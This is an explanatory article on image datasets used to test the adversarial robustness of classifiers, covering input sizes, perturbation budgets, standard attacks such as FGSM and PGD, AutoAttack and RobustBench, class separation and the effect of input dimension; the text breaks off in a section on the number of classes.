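# Image datasets for testing adversarial robustness: class counts, colour and what each can show

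## What is measured, and the datasets at a glance

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A classifier can label almost every ordinary test photograph correctly and still fail on most of them after changes that a person would not notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on the problem at more than 3,000.

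Eight public datasets of labelled images are in common use for these tests. MNIST holds handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST holds clothing, shoes and bags, both in greyscale. The other six are in colour: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday things), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs), ImageNet-1k (photographs in 1,000 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (a shrunken selection from ImageNet-1k). The datasets have from 10 to 1,000 classes, and each image has from 784 to about 150,000 values. A robustness score is a percentage of the images in one dataset, so 60% on MNIST and 60% on ImageNet are quite different results.

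### Images as numbers

A computer stores an image as one or more grids of numbers, called channels. A greyscale image has one channel, in which each number gives the brightness of one pixel. A colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each number normally takes up eight bits, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Datasets differ in whether 0 means dark or light. In MNIST, 0 is the white background and 255 is black ink (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, inverted their product photographs, so the background is also near 0.

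CIFAR-10, one of two CIFAR sets made by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, stores each colour image as one byte for the label and 3,072 bytes for the pixels: 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. The first 32 pixel bytes are the red values of the top row.

Height times width times channels gives the input dimension, d, which is the number of values an attacker can change:

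- MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: 28 × 28 × 1 = 784
- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN: 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072
- Tiny ImageNet: 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288
- ImageNet-1k at its usual input size: 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. Programs usually divide every value by 255, so it lies between 0 and 1. Researchers quote the size of a change on that scale, so 8/255 means a change of eight steps on the original scale of 0 to 255.

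A classifier uses these d numbers to compute a score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. A dataset's makers split its images into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute scores, until the correct class tends to score highest on the training images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained classifier gets right. In a neural network, one can also calculate how each score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and most attacks depend on this calculation.

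### Adversarial examples and threat models

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let δ be a list of d changes, one for each value in the image. Croce and colleagues count δ as a successful adversarial perturbation if it belongs to a set Δ of permitted changes and the classifier gives its highest score on x + δ to a class other than y. The altered image x + δ is then an adversarial example. Without Δ, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and count the new answer as an error. Researchers try to choose Δ so that the true label stays the same for every permitted change.

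Usually Δ contains every change up to a certain size, and two measures of size dominate:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.031. The L∞ norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. The single-value change is therefore much larger than the first by L∞ but smaller by L2.

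The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. The usual budget differs between datasets. Under the L∞ norm, for example, Croce and colleagues' leaderboard uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

A threat model states in full what the attacker knows and may do. It covers the norm and the budget, the attacker's access to the model, and the attacker's goal. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, which may be full scores or just the winning class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance.

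Norm limits are a rough proxy for "a person would not notice". A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels greatly, so a small L∞ limit excludes it, although any driver could still read the sign. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient, and cite work on other changes, such as spatial distortions and colour shifts. Norms remain in use partly because they are easy to state and check.

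### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

The ideal measure is the share of test images for which no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general. For norm-bounded changes, it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the share.

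Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack at a particular budget. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so this figure is an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof rules out every harmful change within the budget. A proof method can fail on an image that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. In order:

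certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under an attack ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack breaks 35 of those 90, which leaves a measured robust accuracy of 55%. A proof shows that 40 of the remaining 55 images have no adversarial example. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%, because it is unknown whether the other 15 images have one.

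Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two has caused most of the trouble in this field. An attack with a badly chosen step size or too few steps will make a model look more robust than it is. So will a defence that merely hides the information an attack relies on, which is called gradient obfuscation. Certified figures cannot overstate robustness, but Croce and colleagues note that they often fall far below the true value, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Their leaderboard therefore ranks models by upper bounds.

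### FGSM and PGD

Both of the basic white-box attacks use the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

- x is the original image.
- x′ is the attacked image.
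- y is the correct label.
- ε is the perturbation budget.
- L is the loss.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, a list of d numbers that give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.
- sign replaces each of those numbers by +1, −1 or 0, so that only its direction counts.

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no attack within the same L∞ budget could raise it more. Each pixel value can change by at most ε, and changing every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Thousands of tiny contributions add up, which helps explain why an invisible change can have such a large effect.

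Real losses curve, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and the step size α is normally smaller than ε. If a step produces an image that isn't permitted, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest one that is. Under L∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that rises at every step reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection cancels any further rise. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and researchers often repeat it from several such points. For an L2 budget, the step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

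FGSM is PGD with one step, α = ε and no random start. It takes little compute, but robust accuracy measured only with FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because PGD regularly causes errors on images that the model classifies correctly under FGSM.

### Adversarial training, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. At each training step the algorithm attacks the current images, typically with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. In effect it looks for weights θ that solve

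minimise over θ: the average, over training images, of max L(x + δ, y) for all δ within the budget

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. With ten PGD steps, each weight update also needs about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. The extra computation hardly matters on 28 × 28 digits, but on more than a million ImageNet photographs it limits who can run the experiment. The defence also targets one norm and one perturbation budget, so a fair test uses the same threat model as training. Croce and colleagues list a mismatch between training and test threat models among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark.

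AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss; the other uses a loss that is based on the gap between scores and stays the same when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third, FAB, is a targeted attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method, so hidden gradients do not stop it. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. AutoAttack needs no tuning, which removes one common source of flattering results.

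RobustBench is a public leaderboard and model library that uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation and also accepts adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence. Before it existed, researchers commonly tested new attacks on the same two defended models per dataset, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become overfitted to those models. Their rules exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation inside each prediction. Such designs often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

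The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A further attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%, a difference of two images out of 10,000.

The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for norm-bounded attacks. It does not include MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, so readers of papers on those datasets need to check more carefully which attack produced the score.

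### The eight datasets

| Dataset | Subject | Year | Training images | Test images | Classes | Resolution | Colour | Input dimension (d) | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1998 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 784 | Roughly |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes, bags | 2017 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 784 | Yes |
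| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 2009 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 3,072 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects, scenes, people | 2009 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 3,072 | Yes |
| SVHN | House-number digits | 2011 | 73,257 (plus 531,131 extra) | 26,032 | 10 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 3,072 | No |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 2011 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 43 | Varies; often resized to 32 × 32 | Colour | 3,072 at 32 × 32 | No |
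| Tiny ImageNet | Objects and animals | 2015 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | 200 | 64 × 64 | Colour | 12,288 | Yes |
| ImageNet-1k | Objects and animals | 2012 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) | 1,000 | Varies; usually 224 × 224 after resizing and cropping | Colour | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | Roughly |

ImageNet-1k is the part of ImageNet used in the 2012 edition of an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories for the whole of ImageNet, and 1,431,167 images in 1,000 categories for the 2012 contest set. The contest set has 1,281,167 training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, which are kept separate for checking a model during development. *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018) also gives the figure of 50,000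 validation images. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so robustness papers report results on the validation images.

Tiny ImageNet began as a student challenge, offered on Stanford CS231n's *Course Project* page in 2015. *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*, a copy of a course assignment on notebook.community, lists 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images for each of the 200 classes, with the test labels withheld. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* gives the same counts and confirms that the images are in colour. Because the test labels are withheld, a "test accuracy" on Tiny ImageNet, as on ImageNet, is normally a validation accuracy. This matters if the researchers also used the validation images to choose between versions of their model.

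GTSRB and ImageNet pictures come in many sizes, so they must be resized for a network with a fixed input size. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the dataset, gives image sizes up to 250 × 250, since each picture includes a border around the sign. The researcher therefore chooses the input dimension for GTSRB. With three channels, it is 3,072 at 32 × 32 and would be 4,800 at 40 × 40, the size to which Stallkamp and colleagues scaled the images when they computed features. ImageNet models also differ in their input size. Attacks normally act on the resized image, so ε limits changes to that version and not to the original photograph.

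Published descriptions sometimes get these facts wrong. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes ImageNet images as 256 × 256, a common size after preprocessing. The GTSRB listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, gives 42 categories instead of 43.

The training count of 39,209 comes from the same listing. With the 12,630 test images, the total is 51,839, one fewer than the 51,840 that Stallkamp and colleagues report. The missing image seems to be from the training set, because they took exactly 30 video frames of each physical sign and 39,209 is one short of a multiple of 30.

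More seriously, that method means the 12,630 GTSRB test images show only 421 different signs. For 10,000 independent images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. For GTSRB, the same formula gives 0.4 points if one counts images and 2.4 if one counts signs. The true standard error lies somewhere between, depending on how similar the frames of each sign are, so a one-point lead on GTSRB may mean very little.

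Class balance affects how to read an average accuracy. Xiao and colleagues put exactly 7,000 images in each Fashion-MNIST class, and Krizhevsky put exactly 1,000 test images in each CIFAR-10 class and 100 in each CIFAR-100 class. Every class in those sets therefore has equal weight in the score. Common signs count for more in GTSRB, and low digits count for more in SVHN because house numbers contain more of them. A model could be fragile on a rare GTSRB sign and lose almost nothing in overall robust accuracy.

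The colour column describes the image files, which may differ from what a model received. SVHN images have three channels, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. But Netzer, Wang and colleagues, who introduced SVHN in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, ran their first experiments on greyscale versions. An attacker can change 1,024 values in a greyscale version, instead of 3,072 in the colour original.

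A robust accuracy describes one model under one attack at one budget, on one set of images. People who measure it are almost always interested in other images. Those who test a traffic-sign reader on GTSRB care about signs on the road, and those who test a new defence on CIFAR-10 hope it will also work on larger pictures with more classes. How much can they infer from a score on one of these datasets about another dataset, or about images outside all of them?

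## Setting the perturbation size for each dataset

The perturbation budget differs between datasets, so it has to be checked before a score from one is applied to another. On MNIST, an attacker may usually change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 allowed on CIFAR-10 and about nineteen times the 4/255 allowed on ImageNet.

### The customary budgets

The perturbation limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 probably come mainly from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 and another on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They measured robust accuracies of 89.3% and 45.8% under their strongest PGD attacks, and invited others to break both models. The models became standard targets for new attacks, which helped to establish the limits. Mądry and colleagues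 wanted the permitted changes to keep an image perceptually similar to the original. They also pointed out that robust classification is impossible at limits above 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image uniform grey. Yet an earlier paper, which tested only with FGSM, had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

The usual perturbation size for ImageNet has fallen. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues used 16/255, the size that three of the tested defences were designed to withstand. RobustBench uses 4/255, which Croce and colleagues took from the literature.

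Some researchers use smaller budgets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. A third norm, L1, adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses separate L1 budgets for the CIFAR sets and for ImageNet.

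| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Where the budget comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues; also the RobustBench budget |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 1.0 | Dong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | RobustBench, same as CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.5 | RobustBench, same as CIFAR-10 |
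| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | L1 | 2 and 4 | *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, for undefended models |
| SVHN | L∞ | 0.031 (about 8/255) | Yang and colleagues, same as CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 16/255 | Older defences; Dong and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2 | 12.3 at 224 × 224 | Dong and colleagues, converted from their size-adjusted figure |
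| ImageNet | L1 | 10 and 20 | *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, for undefended models |
| Restricted ImageNet | L∞ | 0.005 | Yang and colleagues, after earlier work on the same dataset |

RobustBench sets no perturbation size for Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, so anyone who tests on them has to choose one and justify it. Where a leaderboard does set a size, researchers tend to use it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models, all of which fell under four settings: CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 (98 models), CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5 (20), CIFAR-100 at L∞ 8/255 (38) and ImageNet at L∞ 4/255 (30).

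### Converting between units

On the 0–255 pixel scale, the MNIST perturbation budget of 0.3 is 76.5, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The Restricted ImageNet budget of 0.005 is about 1.3.

The largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget allows is ε√d, which the attacker reaches by moving every value by the full ε:

- MNIST at 0.3: 0.3 × √784 = 8.4
- CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74
- ImageNet at 4/255: 0.0157 × √150,528 = 6.09

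ImageNet's L∞ budget is half that of CIFAR-10, but it allows an L2 change 3.5 times as large because each ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

An L2 budget should also be stated with the image size. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 0.5 moves each value by 0.5/√3,072, or 2.3 grey levels. The same change moves each value by 4.6 levels on MNIST and a third of a level on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues account for this on ImageNet by dividing the L2 norm by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. Their limit for this normalized distance is √0.001, or about 8 levels per value. Their CIFAR-10 limit of 1.0 is equivalent to 4.6 levels per value, so their ImageNet attacker has a larger budget per value as well as more values to change.

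An L2 attacker can also change a single value by the full 0.5, while an L∞ attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, so neither set of permitted changes contains the other. Bunzel gives a mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 76.36% for the L2 models and 53.44% for the L∞ models, and considers the L2 budget the weaker threat. The 23-point difference is not evidence of progress in L2 defences.

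*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a general rule for matching budgets across norms and image sizes: ε_p = ε∞ × d^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives the ε√d above. Setting p = 1 converts 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to an L1 budget of 96, far above the 2 and 4 in the table, so the usual L1 tests only make sense as tests of changes concentrated in a few places.

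The rule matches the average size of the change per value, which is only loosely related to what a person sees. Mądry and colleagues remark that an L2 change of 4.5 on MNIST could confuse even a human. A change of that size could turn 20 pixels from blank to full ink. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows a larger L2 change, up to 8.4, but limits the change in each pixel to 0.3.

### Applying ε after normalisation

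Many programs subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation before passing images to the network. If the attack code applies ε to these normalised values, the true budget in each channel is ε times that channel's standard deviation.

Applying the perturbation limit to normalised images without first dividing it by the standard deviation weakens the attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. The usual standard deviation for the red channel of CIFAR-10 is 0.247, so a limit of 8 grey levels becomes 8 × 0.247, or about 2. On MNIST, where the standard deviation is 0.308, a limit of 76.5 levels becomes 23.6. On ImageNet, the standard deviations are near 0.225, so a limit of 4 levels becomes 0.9, and rounding the image back to whole grey levels could remove much of the perturbation.

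The attack code may also clip already normalised values to the range from 0 to 1. In normalised units, the red channel of CIFAR-10 runs from about −2 to 2, so this clipping squeezes every red value into 0.491–0.738 on the original scale. That badly distorts the image and makes the model look worse than it is.

The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. Otherwise, one has to divide ε by each channel's standard deviation and convert the clipping limits too. Either way, one can quickly check the result by converting a few attacked images back to pixels and confirming that the largest change matches the size the paper will report, such as 8 levels.

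Readers can make the same mistake with published figures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the size of their test attacks as a percentage of the pixel range, but they give the training ε in normalised units and tell readers to multiply it by 0.2 to convert it. A training value of 0.0005 in their graphs therefore means 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 scale.

### Class separation

Yang and colleagues measured class separation to try to determine whether a given perturbation budget ε is small enough that a classifier could, in principle, get every image right. For each training and test image, they found the L∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must fail on one of the two. Perfect robust accuracy therefore requires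 a separation of at least 2ε.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Mean distance, training to training | Smallest distance, training to training, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 0.012 |
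| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.000 |

All four datasets pass. MNIST would also pass at the more common ε of 0.3, but by a much smaller margin, because 2ε would then be 0.6.

Two of the figures depend on removing a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues found one picture that appears twice, labelled 1 and 5, and another close pair in which one label is clearly wrong. They removed three of the 73,257 images to get 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pictures that appear once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy images. With such duplicates left in, the smallest distance is zero. A few images can change a minimum taken over tens of thousands, and adding images can only lower it. The measurement did not include SVHN's extra training images.

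Yang and colleagues prove from this separation that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class nearest to its input. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 grey levels, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

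The argument was a reply to researchers who thought accuracy and robustness might be inherently at odds. Yang and colleagues point out that one well-known proof of such a conflict, which uses overlapping classes, applies only when ε is at least 2r. They also trained ordinary network designs on the test images, an unusual step, to show that these designs can represent a robust solution. The networks reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10.

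On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the training images was about 93%. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods generalise badly and that these methods cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They may be right, but nobody has yet found a method that removes the trade-off. In Bunzel's comparison, robust models averaged 7.6 points lower clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 under L∞, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet than undefended models of the same or a related design.

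### What class separation leaves out

The proof covers every possible image in each class, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. But an attacker can use an image that nobody would collect. The distance to the nearest stored image of another class also differs from the distance at which a person would change the label.

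If a handwritten 7 differs from a 1 only by a bar of full ink across the top, the L∞ distance between them is 1, so r is 0.5. Under a nearest-class rule, the digit would count as a 1 until the bar reached half strength. A person might see a 7 well before that, especially if the attacker also faded the rest of the digit. Conversely, shifting a 1 sideways by a few pixels gives an L∞ distance close to 1, but the digit is plainly still a 1.

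The random-label column gives another reason for caution. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels, the smallest distances between classes fell sharply, which they take as evidence that images of the same class lie closer together. But the mean distance on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. With ten shuffled classes, the nearest image with a different label is usually the nearest image overall. So a typical CIFAR-10 image is about as close to some image of another class as it is to its nearest neighbour overall. L∞ distance between photographs seems to have little to do with what they show.

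Class separation can therefore rule out a budget that is too large, but it cannot show that a budget is safe. Budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 both pass the separation test, yet people relabel some MNIST digits altered by no more than 0.3, and some CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable when attacked within 8/255. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) set ε equal to r, which gives 27/255 for CIFAR-10. They used it for random noise, which rarely forms a new object. 27/255 would need to be checked with human viewers before being used as an attack budget.

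### Other ways to choose a budget

*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, lowers the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a greyscale medical dataset, to avoid changing the images' true labels. It keeps 8/255 for its other datasets. MNIST is also greyscale, but its usual budget is about 25 times as large as TissueMNIST's, so the choice of budget evidently depends more on what the images show than on the number of channels.

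*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes the perturbation sizes in its field as arbitrary choices for each dataset and proposes to calculate them. Its adversarial success rate is

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (clean accuracy)

One picks a target for η and finds the ε that produces it. For a model with 90% clean accuracy and a target of 0.5, that is the ε at which accuracy falls to 45%. This guarantees that the test is neither too easy nor too hard for that model. But ε then depends on the model used to set it, and a fragile model will yield a tiny ε, so every model in a comparison has to be tested at the same ε.

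Testing at a single budget can also miss a change in how models rank. Dong and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with one trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output. The TRADES model was ahead at a budget of 0.05 and behind at 0.15. They recommend plotting accuracy against ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the same for attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. Once an attack has found the size of that change for every test image, one can calculate the accuracy at any budget. A curve also lets readers compare a model with results at a budget its makers did not choose.

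### Resizing the same images

Datasets differ in so many ways at once that a comparison between MNIST and ImageNet says little about image size. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept each dataset's pictures and changed only their resolution. They used three sizes for each:

- MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: 14 × 14, 28 × 28 and 56 × 56
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64
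- ImageNet: 56 × 56, 112 × 112 and 224 × 224

They trained a network for each size and attacked it at L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM (a repeated FGSM much like PGD) and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. They tested each network without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, and with total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths the image.

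For undefended models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the smallest images were the most robust, with one exception. Pan and Zufelt suggest that a small image gives the attacker fewer values to change or stops the network from overfitting. The first idea fits the arithmetic above, since at 16/255 the largest possible L2 change is 0.88 on a 14 × 14 image and 3.5 on a 56 × 56 one.

The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, where the original 32 × 32 images gave the best results under every attack, probably because a 16 × 16 image has lost detail that a network needs to tell 100 similar classes apart. The accuracy of undefended ImageNet models fell to between 0% and 3.1% at every image size, too low to show a trend. On CIFAR-10, the networks for resized images did not train properly from scratch, so Pan and Zufelt started them from the 32 × 32 weights, which makes that comparison weaker.

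With compression the order often reversed, and larger images did better at small budgets. Smoothing a 14 × 14 digit destroys much of it, and on MNIST at 2, 4 and 8/255, TVM did more damage to the small images than the attack had. At 16/255 the large images lost their advantage in many cases, and 56 × 56 digits did far worse than 14 × 14 ones under TVM with BIM or PGD. On ImageNet, the 224 × 224 images stayed ahead at every budget under TVM but did very poorly at 8 and 16/255 under JPEG. DeepFool was an exception throughout. Both defences undid most of its damage at every budget, presumably because the attack stops just past the decision boundary and a little smoothing moves the image back.

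This reversal is doubtful evidence about robustness. Dong and colleagues count input transformations such as JPEG compression among the defences that better attacks have already broken. Pan and Zufelt also left out adversarial training, the defence used to achieve nearly all the scores that people now compare.

### Does a larger input itself cause vulnerability?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues think it does, for networks as people usually build them. Their argument has four steps:

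1. As with FGSM, a small L∞ change can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
2. If a typical entry has size g, that sum is d × g.
3. Programmers usually start a network with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d for a neuron with d inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength. So g shrinks only like 1/√d.
4. The possible rise in the loss therefore grows like ε × d/√d, which is ε√d.

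By this rule, an ImageNet network is 7 (√49) times as vulnerable as a CIFAR-10 network at the same ε, and 3.5 times as vulnerable at the usual ε for each dataset. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the rule for a broad family of networks before training, but rely on experiments for trained networks.

Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019), attributed the problem to the data instead. They showed that robustness gets harder in high dimensions for any classifier, provided the images of each class are spread widely over the space of possible images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are not spread out this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. They add that higher resolution should make classification easier.

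To test their view, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient entries grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger PGD training weakened the trend until it disappeared, and PGD-trained networks then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size.

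Enlarging an image by copying its pixels cannot make the task itself harder. A classifier could recover the small image by averaging each block of copies, and if no pixel has changed by more than ε, no average has either. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the networks. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem isn't needed to explain the effect, though this doesn't refute the theorem, because enlarged images violate its assumption.

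The attacks in this experiment changed pixels by only 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one grey level. At 8/255, an undefended CIFAR-10 network already scores close to zero on images of the normal size, so enlarging them could hardly lower its accuracy further. The √d effect matters mainly for undefended networks at very small perturbation sizes, and most published comparisons use other settings.

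Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 and shrank them. PGD-trained networks did better on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones, so for robust models real extra detail seems to help more than it hurts. Resizing changes both the input size and the number of directions in which an attacker can change the image. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the two by keeping the input at 3 × 224 × 224 and confining the attacker to a subspace with fewer directions. If the loss were linear with gradient entries of similar size, an L∞ attacker who could change only a quarter of the values would need four times the ε to raise the loss by the same amount.

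Input dimension is a poor explanation for the differences between datasets on today's leaderboards. CIFAR-100 has the same input dimension and L∞ budget as CIFAR-10, but its mean robust accuracy in Bunzel's data is 32.12%, compared with 53.44% for CIFAR-10.

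## What the number of classes changes

Mean robust accuracy differs by 21 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which probably explains part of the gap. It is hard to say how much, because the two datasets also differ in training images per class and in how alike the classes are.

### Boundaries near an image

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. An untargeted attack succeeds once it moves an image out of the region of its correct class, y. A targeted attack has to move it into one particular other region. Let r_k be the size of the smallest change that makes the model answer k. Then:

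- an untargeted attack needs a change of size min r_k, over all k ≠ y
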